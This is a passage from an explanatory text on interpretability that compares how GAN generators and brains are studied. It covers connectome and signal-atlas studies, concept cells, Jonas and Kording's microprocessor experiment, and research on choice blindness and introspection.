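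### Stimulating a worm one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured the signals directly. They bred worms whose neurons contained a light-sensitive protein system that let a laser activate them, and another protein that glowed more brightly when a neuron was active. Coloured markers helped the researchers identify each cell. They held a worm still, aimed the laser at one neuron for a fraction of a second, and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. They repeated this with another neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm.

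The researchers used 113 worms to measure 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head, counting each pair twice because a signal can go either way. Only 1,310 of the measured pairs, about 6%, passed a strict statistical test for a "functional connection", meaning that activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. Many of the others passed neither this test nor the test for having no connection.

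A functional connection covers every route between two neurons, including routes through other cells, just like the totals that backpropagation computes in the kitchen generator. The shortest path in the wiring diagram between functionally connected neurons averaged 2.1 steps.

Randi and colleagues then tested whether the wiring could have predicted these results. They built a simulation that took the strength of each connection from the connectome, estimated its sign from the genes each neuron uses, and made standard assumptions about timing. When they stimulated the simulated neurons, pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. Over all pairs, however, the agreement was poor. R² was below zero, which means the predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average response.

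The simulation may have had the right connections but the wrong strengths, so Randi and colleagues fitted the strength and sign of every connection to the measurements, without adding any connections that the connectome lacked. The simulation then matched the measurements better, but still poorly. A large fraction of the neuron pairs with a direct synapse showed no functional connection.

Part of the explanation is that neurons can communicate without synapses. They release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it, but all three responded strongly. In mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally, the responses were weaker or absent.

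The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that had a functional connection in ordinary worms but none in the mutants, and some of these signals took less than a second. The mutants also matched the wiring diagram somewhat better than ordinary worms did, as expected if the missing signals caused part of the mismatch. But the match was still poor, so neuropeptides released in this way can't explain all of the mismatch. Some of the simulation's assumptions about timing may be wrong. The worms' responses also varied between trials in size, shape and sometimes sign.

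The signals in the atlas may differ from those of healthy worms, because the altered worms used in the experiment crawled at less than a quarter of the normal speed. The atlas also cannot show effects that depend on two neurons together, because Randi and colleagues activated only one neuron at a time. They name studying such effects as a task for future work.

The atlas was still the best available predictor of which of the worm's neurons tend to be active together when nobody stimulates them. Randi and colleagues tested this against recordings of spontaneous activity in other worms. Synapse counts predicted the pattern badly, and the simulation did a little better. Predictions from the atlas's measured signals were most accurate when the researchers drove the model from six well-chosen neurons.

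It also showed that activating the neuron AVJ, which earlier work had linked to forward movement after egg-laying, excited AVD, a neuron associated with backward movement. Other researchers have used the atlas to check their own models. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a core set of neurons involved in crawling and stimulates them one by one to produce a map that can be compared with the real one. Without stimulation, the simulated network settled into a state that favoured moving forward, a bias that others had found in the worm's own network.

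### Larger wiring diagrams

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million chemical synapses. Two models based on this wiring have done well, which is perhaps surprising given the worm.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the fly's brain with very simple artificial neurons that add up their inputs and fire when the total is high enough. Synapse counts set the strength of each connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter set its sign. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones the fly needs to extend its proboscis and feed. Experiments on real flies largely confirmed these predictions.

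In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They fixed the connections between 64 types of neuron according to the connectome, then trained the unknown quantities, such as how quickly each type responds, until the network could detect motion in films. Although they gave it no recordings of neural activity, its neurons behaved like those measured in flies in 26 earlier studies.

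Wiring can sometimes be enough to predict what single neurons do. The fly models may have succeeded because they were tested on pathways with known functions, from tasting sugar to feeding or from the eye to motion detection. Randi and colleagues scored predictions for pairs of neurons throughout the worm's head, regardless of function. They also suggest that drifting neuropeptides may be especially effective in an animal as small as the worm.

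In mammals, researchers have mapped only fragments of the brain neuron by neuron. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the MICrONS Consortium (2025) mapped about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells, not all of them neurons, and about half a billion synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of around 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched films, so they could compare each neuron's responses with its connections. Neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect. But many of the fibres in the block come from elsewhere in the brain, and nobody can trace those back to their source.

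Nobody has an atlas of signals for such a block either, though the tools are improving. Medical Xpress' *'Star Wars-style' holograms to communicate with the brain* (2024) describes a system at Berkeley that lets a researcher activate one neuron and measure the responses of 999 others. Repeating this for each neuron would produce a table of about a million entries. The Allen Institute's *Neuropixels Opto sheds new light into deepest regions of the brain* presents a probe that can record and manipulate neurons far below the surface.

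### Does a single neuron stand for anything?

We could have a complete table of signals and still not know what they represent. In 1972, the physiologist Horace Barlow argued in *Single Units and Sensation* that researchers should look for the answer in single neurons. According to his "neuron doctrine", a perception consists of activity in a few neurons in a large, mostly silent population, and each active neuron represents something about as complex as the meaning of a word.

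The best-known evidence that a single neuron can respond to a particular person comes from Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They recorded neurons in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. One neuron responded to various photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to other people. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and even her written name. Such neurons later became known as concept cells.

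Each person must have many neurons that respond to Jennifer Aniston. The electrodes reached a tiny fraction of the neurons in the region, and the patients saw only about a hundred pictures, so the study would have been very unlikely to find such a neuron if there were only one. A neuron that responded to one person out of a hundred pictures would probably also respond to others among the thousands of people and things that the patient knew. In a later session, the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who appeared with her in the same television series.

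Elsewhere in the brain, many neurons respond to mixtures of things. This is called mixed selectivity, and it resembles the polysemantic neurons of artificial networks. It can be useful. Suppose a monkey should press a lever when exactly one of two lights is on. One neuron, x, is 1 when the left light is on, and another, y, is 1 when the right light is on. A later neuron that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, t, cannot solve the task from these two inputs:

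```
only left on:    a > t
only right on:   b > t
neither on:      0 ≤ t
both on:         a + b ≤ t
```

Here a and b are the weights of x and y. The first two lines imply that a + b is greater than 2t. Because t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b is also greater than t, which contradicts the last line. The task can be solved by adding a neuron, m, that is active only when both lights are on. The sum x + y − 2m is 1 when exactly one light is on and 0 otherwise, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases.

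In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) studied monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, responded to particular combinations of the pictures and the type of task. The researchers altered the data so that no neuron's average response distinguished one type of task from the other. They could still work out the type of task from the activity of the whole population, because the neurons' responses to combinations still carried that information. Someone looking for individual neurons that each represented the type of task would have missed it.

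In population accounts, the thing to explain is the joint pattern of activity across neurons, rather than each neuron separately. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) compares the two views by testing whether directions make more sense to people than single neurons do, with an automatic test in place of paid volunteers. The test takes the pictures that most activate a neuron or direction, then checks whether a measure of visual similarity can pick out which of two new pictures belongs with them. In image classifiers, some directions did better than individual neurons, and the result largely carried over to recordings from visual areas of the brain.

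Researchers can decode the activity of a population of neurons very well without explaining how the population works. For example, *Brain2GAN* uses recordings from many sites in a monkey's visual areas to estimate a latent vector, from which a GAN reconstructs the picture the monkey saw.

Simple labels can also leave out much of what happens in a brain area. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) lists models that people built by hand to be easy to understand but that later failed to account for what neurons do. One example involves grid cells, which fire when a rat reaches any of a set of regularly spaced places. Grid cells are real and easy to interpret, but models made only of grid cells could not reproduce the activity of the brain area where they occur. Concept cells may also be real and easy to name, while the neurons around them do much of the processing and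 have no simple label.

### Finding a neuron's preferred picture with a generator

Both sides of this dispute depend on which pictures the researchers choose to show. *How machine intelligence helps in translating the neural code* (Ponce, 2020) describes a way around this, which Ponce and his colleagues published in 2019. They used an image generator to search for pictures that activate one neuron in a monkey's visual cortex.

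The generator turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Each experiment began with 40 codes that produced formless textures. Over two or three minutes, the monkey looked at these pictures while an electrode recorded the neuron. A genetic algorithm then kept the codes whose pictures had produced the most spikes (brief electrical pulses) from the neuron and altered them slightly to make the next set.

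In Ponce's example, a dark spot appeared first, then another beside it, then a curved line around them. After tens of minutes, the picture looked something like a face. The neuron also responded to photographs of faces, but the synthetic picture activated it more strongly than any of them. For other neurons, the search produced faces surrounded by a reddish-brown texture like monkey fur, or shapes that nobody could identify as any kind of object.

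Ponce calls the generator a GAN, but it was trained differently from the kitchen generator. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, which uses the same generator, describes the training. CaffeNet, a network that classifies photographs, processed photographs from the ImageNet collection. For each photograph, the generator received the activations of the neurons in CaffeNet's fc6 layer as its code and learned to reconstruct the photograph from them. Its developers also trained it against a discriminator, as in an ordinary GAN.

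The generator's codes describe pictures using features that CaffeNet had learned for telling human categories apart, so a search through them may reach eyes and faces more easily than a search through raw pixels would. This influence is limited, because the generator can also make countless combinations of spots, curves and textures that depict nothing, and only the monkey's neuron determined which images the search kept.

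Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested the method on units in image classifiers, where they could run far more trials than with a monkey. Even if the search reliably finds a picture that activates a neuron strongly, other pictures may do so too. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to pictures with little or no connection in meaning. For example, one neuron may respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. These pictures might share a feature, such as a row of repeated parts, that people overlook because they see whole objects.

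Even a perfect description of what activates a neuron would leave out what the rest of the brain does with its signal. It is hard to judge how much this omission matters in a brain, because nobody has a correct account of how the brain works to check the description against.

### Studying a chip as if it were a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a system whose workings people already know, the MOS 6502 computer chip from 1975. It has 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, traced its wiring and built an exact simulation. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall), which they treated as three kinds of behaviour.

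Jonas and Kording could say in advance what a good explanation of the chip would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. The part that adds is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. An earlier thought experiment, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014), had imagined neuroscientists learning a lot about a computer without reaching an explanation like this, and Jonas and Kording carried out the experiments.

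In the first, they damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game got as far as drawing its first picture:

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two of the three | 200 |
| Only one | 186 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the stated total.)

No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, but researchers who knew nothing else about the chip might conclude that some of the last 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors". Suppose that, of the three games, only Donkey Kong uses a certain kind of subtraction while starting up. Damaging a transistor needed for that subtraction would stop Donkey Kong but not the other two games. If the researchers added a fourth game that used the same subtraction, the damage would stop that game too, and they could no longer call the transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor",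 although the transistor itself had not changed.

Disabling the transistor did stop Donkey Kong from starting, but that doesn't mean the transistor's function is to start Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording say the experiment would have been more meaningful if they had made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one addition. Ablating units in a GAN has the advantage that researchers can see which part of a picture changes, rather than only whether a game fails to start.

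The other methods also found patterns, several of them strikingly similar to those in brains:

| Method | What it found | Why that was little help |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" with different roles | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The examples had no direct role in setting it |
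| Comparing 64 transistors with each other | Weak links between pairs, but strong coordination overall | Very simple interactions produced the same pattern |
| Averaging activity over small areas | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one area's past activity predicts another's future activity | Some real influences, such as registers on the accumulator | It also linked two independent parts and missed a real influence |
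| Reducing all the activity to six basic patterns | Matches with the chip's clock and its switch between reading and writing | Neither shows how the chip processes information |

The chip stores numbers in the registers and the accumulator listed in the fifth row. The second row is directly relevant to Ponce's method because it shows that a component can respond strongly and reliably to a feature of a picture even if its role has little to do with that feature. In the last row, the method did recover signals that matter to the chip, but Jonas and Kording recognised them only because they already had a list of 25 known signals for comparison.

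The complete wiring diagram made it possible to simulate the chip exactly, which no one has done for the worm. But no available method could show from the diagram that part of the chip adds numbers.

### Was it a fair test?

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that when Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, some people wished they had done it themselves, while others thought he was attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador said the paper expressed what most thoughtful people believed but had not said aloud. Christof Koch, another neuroscientist, welcomed its "message of humility".

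Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains vary in their responses, have many spare circuits, change as they learn, and evolved rather than being designed. A chip's program is also separate from its hardware, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware". NeuWrite San Diego's *Are computers like brains* (2017) goes further and treats the study as more evidence that brains are not computers, rather than as a judgment on neuroscience.

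Sejnowski's point about software is a good one, because Donkey Kong is stored outside the processor and nobody could have found it by damaging transistors. A brain has no such division, so a neuron that serves one behaviour is more plausible than a transistor that serves one game. Jonas and Kording themselves mention that removing certain single neurons in the worm, or the H1 neuron in the fly, markedly affects behaviour.

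His other points make the brain look harder to study than the chip. Researchers learn less from damaging one part if another can take over its work. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes how this problem, known as degeneracy, undermined an earlier plan for mapping the human brain. Researchers had hoped to combine studies of brain damage, which would show which areas are necessary for a task, with scans that would show which areas are sufficient. If different systems can produce the same behaviour, there may be no area that is both.

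Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, examined the problem in a system closer to a brain than the chip was. They trained a small neural network to play an arcade game, then removed its neurons and connections one at a time and in many combinations. Single removals gave a biased picture of each part's contribution, and combined removals revealed important details that the single ones had missed. The network had no separate software, so that difference between chips and brains can't explain why single removals failed.

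Jonas and Kording claim only that the methods they tried would not lead to an understanding of the chip, not that neuroscientists could never understand one. Someone who suspected that the chip contained adders could have looked for them. Jonas and Kording therefore argue for better theories and for testing methods on known systems first. Pocket's *How brain scientists forgot that brains have owners* connects their result with a 1982 remark by the neuroscientist David Marr, who compared explaining perception by neurons alone to explaining a bird's flight by feathers alone. The fly models fit this advice, because Lappalainen and colleagues knew the wiring but also assumed that the circuit's task was to detect motion.

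It remains unclear how anyone could tell that they had understood a system without having its design to check against. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a test. People who claim to understand a circuit should be able to name the smallest set of changes that would make it behave in a requested new way. They must do this with limited memory, so that they can't try every combination. Under certain assumptions, the paper proves that no general procedure can always pass. It may still be possible to pass the test for particular circuits. The fly's feeding circuit is a promising candidate because Shiu and colleagues could predict which neurons the fly needs to start eating.

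## How far does the comparison with human intelligence hold?

Some people defend artificial networks by pointing out that brains are opaque too. Applied to GANs, the argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can trace a person's thoughts through their neurons.
2. We still credit people with intelligence and often trust them.
3. Nobody can trace a GAN's pictures through its neurons either.
4. An untraceable GAN is therefore no stranger than a person, and we have no more reason to doubt it.

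Step 1 is true for now. Even for a worm with 302 neurons, the wiring diagram predicted the measured signals poorly. But "trace" means different things in steps 1 and 3. Researchers cannot record most of the signals in a person's brain, whereas anyone can record every signal in a published generator and still not know what most of them represent.

The second step is also true, but we credit people with intelligence because they can hold a conversation, find their way home and cope with new problems, not because of their opacity. Boiling water is opaque too, in that nobody can follow every molecule, but we don't consider it intelligent. We trust a particular doctor because of her training and record, and because we can question her.

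The argument therefore counters the claim that a GAN cannot be intelligent because nobody can trace it, but it gives no reason to think that a GAN is intelligent or deserves trust. The kitchen generator's success at generating kitchens is little evidence of whether a similar network would convert a brain scan correctly.

### Comparing a generator with a brain

The opacity of the two systems also differs in its causes:

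| | Kitchen generator | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Access to every value | A full record of one picture takes about 65 megabytes | Researchers can record only a tiny fraction of the neurons |
| Exact replay | The same latent vector gives the same activations | Nobody can return a brain to an earlier state |
| Copying | Anyone can copy the file and experiment on the copy | Nobody can copy a brain |
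| Intervention | Researchers can set any unit to any value and then undo the change | Researchers can reach few neurons, usually in patients who need electrodes for medical reasons |
| Noise | None (StyleGAN adds random noise, but users can save it) | Responses vary from one trial to the next |
| Change while running | The weights stay fixed after training | Experience changes the connections |
| Signals outside the wiring | Rescaling links units that share no weight, but the code specifies how | Chemicals can carry signals between neurons that share no synapse |
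| Size | About 23 million weights and biases | Far larger: a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex alone has about half a billion synapses |
| Giving reasons | Gives none | People readily explain their choices, but not always correctly |

In every row except the last, the generator is easier to study. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) say the same of image classifiers, because researchers have all the information about them and can run any experiment. They add that brains might still have features that make them easier to understand, such as separate parts for separate jobs, or high noise. Noise could help because a brain cannot depend on fine details that noise would drown out.

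GANs are still hard to explain even though researchers can inspect every part of them, so some of their opacity must have causes other than lack of access. Brains seem to share several of these causes, since they too have many interacting parts, neurons that respond to more than one thing, and spare parts that can take over from others.

Size alone does not make a network opaque. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives the example of an artificial network with 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers can describe its state. That network is linear, which makes the six numbers easy to find. The kitchen generator's activations also depend on relatively few numbers, those in the latent vector, but not linearly.

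The same paper raises the question of what it would mean to understand an artificial network when researchers know its connections, its learning rule and every example it was trained on. According to the paper, the answer probably would not directly reveal how biological networks work, since they are far more complex, but the attempt should improve the experiments that neuroscientists design. On this view, GANs are more useful for testing methods of studying the brain than for modelling it.

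### The reasons people give

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that when people explain why they did something, the explanation often does not come from observing their own thinking. The ability to give reasons therefore may not make people less opaque than a generator.

In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. In a similar study of nightgowns, 378 people also favoured the one on the far right.

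In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When the researchers later asked them to name a detergent, those who had learned that pair were more likely to say "Tide" than those who had not. Across eight such cues, the average frequency of the expected answer doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

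Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most then thought of tying a weight to a cord and using it as a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third said the hint had helped. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which was a useless hint. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

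If people do not observe the causes of their behaviour, they must explain it in some other way, and Nisbett and Wilson propose that they use general theories about what tends to cause what. Their evidence includes a study in which 152 students read an upsetting scene from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moved the students said they were. But 86% of the students who read the description said it had increased the scene's effect, and those who had not read it predicted much the same. Both groups could have reached that answer by thinking about what usually upsets readers.

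Under this theory, people can be right when the real cause is obvious and plausible. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their studies cannot show how often people are wrong in everyday life. They add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### Explaining a choice they did not make

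The stocking study shows that position influenced the group, but it cannot identify which people would have chosen differently if the order had been different. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons.

In one experiment, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face that the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those they reported later, they detected no more than 26%. Making the two faces less similar did not help people notice the swaps.

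Raters who did not know which choices had been swapped found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. Some explanations must have been false, because people mentioned something that only the swapped-in face had, as when a person who had chosen a blonde woman said they liked her dark hair. Other explanations fitted only the original face, so people sometimes gave their real reason even while looking at the wrong photograph.

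According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to mention it. The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall and colleagues, 2010), shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and were asked to sample it again while explaining their choice. The researchers had secretly switched the contents, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

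The researchers named the effect "choice blindness". *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. The effect shows that people can give a sincere, detailed reason for a choice they did not make. Their reasons for ordinary choices may still be accurate, but the two kinds of explanation are similar, which makes it harder to tell good ones from bad. The experiments involve quick, low-stakes preferences, so they are weaker evidence about decisions that people work through step by step.

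### In defence of introspection

Critics have challenged both the evidence and the conclusion that Nisbett and Wilson drew from it. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) call Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argue that their new studies do not hold up once one considers "demand characteristics", the cues from which participants guess what a researcher expects. Nisbett and Wilson's own account of the stocking study suggests how such cues could matter. When asked about position, people gave the interviewer a worried glance, as if they had misheard the question or the interviewer was mad. Someone in that situation might deny an influence because the question sounds absurd.

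A more recent defence, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics have asked people about the wrong thing, because the position of the stockings is a cause of the decision process and not part of it. Suppose a shopper looked at each pair from left to right, felt that the last pair was softer and chose it for that reason. She would be wrong about the stockings, which were identical, and unaware that their order had influenced her. But she could still be right that she chose the last pair because she judged it softer.

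This objection is convincing for the stocking study, which did not check what people were thinking as they chose. It is less convincing for the swapped faces, where some people said they had been attracted by a feature that the face they chose did not have. Those people were wrong about the decision itself, or at least about their memory of it.

Even an accurate report would be far less detailed than a trace of individual neurons. The shopper can say that she chose the stockings for their softness, but not which neurons compared them. She describes one intermediate step in words, which other people can question and test, for example by handing her the same stockings in a different order.

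A GAN gives no reasons for the pictures it generates. Someone could attach a language model that wrote a plausible reason for each picture, such as "the room needed more light" for a added window. If those reasons didn't depend on the activations that produced the window, they would resemble the explanations people gave for the swapped faces, and the language model could write equally fluent ones for a picture from a different generator. The labels on units are the nearest equivalent to an intermediate step, but researchers have to find and test those themselves.

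### Do people ask too much of machines?

If the reasons people give for their decisions are so unreliable, it may be unfair to demand better ones from machines. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

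Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes between explaining behaviour by physics, by the design of the system, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday night, a good explanation is that she wants to buy a home and believes she spent too much last week. The explanation doesn't need to describe her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues say that judges and officials also give reasons for their decisions, and that machines making similar decisions should have to meet the same standard. For example, an insurer's program could list how much a driver's age and night-time trips affected the predicted risk of an accident.

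Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) report three experiments suggesting that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Their proposed explanation, as Young (2022) describes it, is that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. This would explain the double standard, but it would not settle whether it is justified.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill separates the double standard argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. Hill argues against the second premise. One reason to doubt it is that humans and AI could both be less transparent than they should be, just as two banks could keep equally poor records and both be at fault.

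Günther and Kasirzadeh defend asking more of machines than of people in some cases. One of their examples is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. An automatic system on the Boeing 737 Max pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor gave the wrong angle. Described in terms of beliefs and desires, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct it. This description leaves out the design's heavy reliance on a single sensor, which mattered most to anyone trying to prevent another crash. Engineers can inspect and change such a design far more easily than anyone can change a brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh think this control makes people more responsible for what the machine does.

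Some networks may have no explanation in terms of reasons. A classifier might depend on a combination of pixel values that people have no concept for. Then no statement like "it believed that dogs have four legs" would help anyone predict its output.

This second argument fits GANs well. Zerilli and colleagues can settle for a list of influential inputs because a driver's age already means something to people, but the kitchen generator's inputs are random numbers. Its nearest equivalent to a motive would be that it was trained to satisfy the discriminator, which is equally true of every picture it makes and so explains none of them. The kind of explanation people give for their own actions would therefore not be useful for a GAN.

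How much this matters depends on how the GAN is used. Few people need to know why a generated image of a kitchen has a window. But if a hospital uses a GAN to convert brain scans from one type to another, doctors need to know when it might add or remove a tumour. Doctors cannot ask the GAN, so developers would have to examine its design, training images and errors, which they can do far more thoroughly than with a human colleague. Even then, they may not be able to explain a particular scan.

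### Understanding how a network learns

Lillicrap and Kording suggest a different target. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but the trained network has millions of weights. They propose understanding it through the short description:

- its architecture, meaning how its layers connect
- its objective, the number that training tries to improve
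- its learning rule, which determines how each weight changes

They think that neuroscientists should do the same with brains, and ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on how far a skill can be compressed. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for the board game Go. They estimate that even the reasonably likely games number about 10¹⁶⁰⁰, based on 800 moves with 100 options each. Ruling out half of them would still leave about 10¹⁵⁹⁹·⁷. They also cite research suggesting that classifiers trained on ImageNet cannot readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and say that people cannot understand even these smaller networks.

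Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the world rather than to the networks. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. No short rule would let anyone work out these facts, so a brain has to store them. Human DNA can hold at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, of innate instructions, and much of it is redundant. They therefore expect the rules that set up a brain to be simpler than what the brain goes on to learn.

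They also reject a common comparison between brains and gases. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each atom because the atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them. Each brain cell may be unique, with a history going back to the animal's birth. The units of a trained generator are not interchangeable either, because each has its own filter.

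This approach has already explained some of the behavior of GANs. The architecture explains why early layers affect large areas of the picture, and the objective and learning rule together explain why the parameters of the Dirac-GAN's two networks oscillate. The training photographs explain why the church generator produces doors in walls but not in clouds.

The architecture, objective, learning rule and training photographs do much less to explain a single picture. If the generator makes one kitchen with a window and another without, these factors are the same for both, so they cannot account for the difference. Only the latent vectors differ, and working out why one of them leads to a window requires the trained weights. The same factors also could not reveal that unit 314 is the one associated with windows, because the generator would make exactly the same pictures if someone swapped unit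 314 with another unit in its layer, along with all their weights.

Explaining a single human thought raises the same problem. If the smell of bread reminds someone of a childhood kitchen, a theory of learning might explain how the memory formed and why the smell can bring it back. It would not explain why the person remembered the kitchen today but not yesterday, when they walked past the same bakery. That would depend on the state of their brain at the time.

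Even if a network cannot be reduced to a few rules, local explanations may still be possible. A generator may contain more knowledge about kitchens than anyone could survey, while the part that placed one window could be small enough to follow. Lillicrap and Kording accept that people may eventually find a meaningful description of trained networks, but they wrote in 2019 that existing methods, including removing units, were still far from providing one. Work on circuits and sparse autoencoders has since produced partial descriptions of some networks, though mostly not of GANs.

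### Concepts "just like we do"?

The full headline of MIT Technology Review's article on *GAN Dissection*, *A neural network can learn to organize the world it sees* (2019), says that the network forms concepts "just like we do". This is a stronger claim than that people and GANs are both opaque. The article's evidence is the units for trees and doors, and the way new doors match their buildings. Bau, quoted in the article, more carefully describes the network's concepts as "closely reminiscent of concepts that humans have given words to". The article also says that this is nowhere near human-level intelligence.

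The similarity is real, but the search method exaggerates it. Bau and colleagues searched for units that matched a list of human categories, so they could only find matches with human categories. Many units matched nothing on the list. Some of these might group parts of pictures in ways that people never would, and the search could not have identified those groupings.

López-Rubio distinguishes a visual category, a set of things that look alike in some relevant way, from a concept, a body of knowledge that people use to classify things and reason about them. He claims only that GANs learn categories, and says that people make the link to a concept afterwards. For instance, a person's concept of a door includes knowing that doors open, can be locked and usually have something behind them. A generator can draw a door in a suitable wall without representing any of this, because the discriminator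 evaluates only the picture.

López-Rubio also sees a resemblance to the ventral stream, a pathway in the human brain that helps to recognise objects. Similar outputs are weak evidence that two systems work alike. A pocket calculator and a child who has memorised the seven times table both give 56 for 7 × 8, but the child remembers the answer and the calculator works it out in binary. To show that GANs form categories as people do, researchers would have to compare the intermediate steps, which they have not yet traced in either system.
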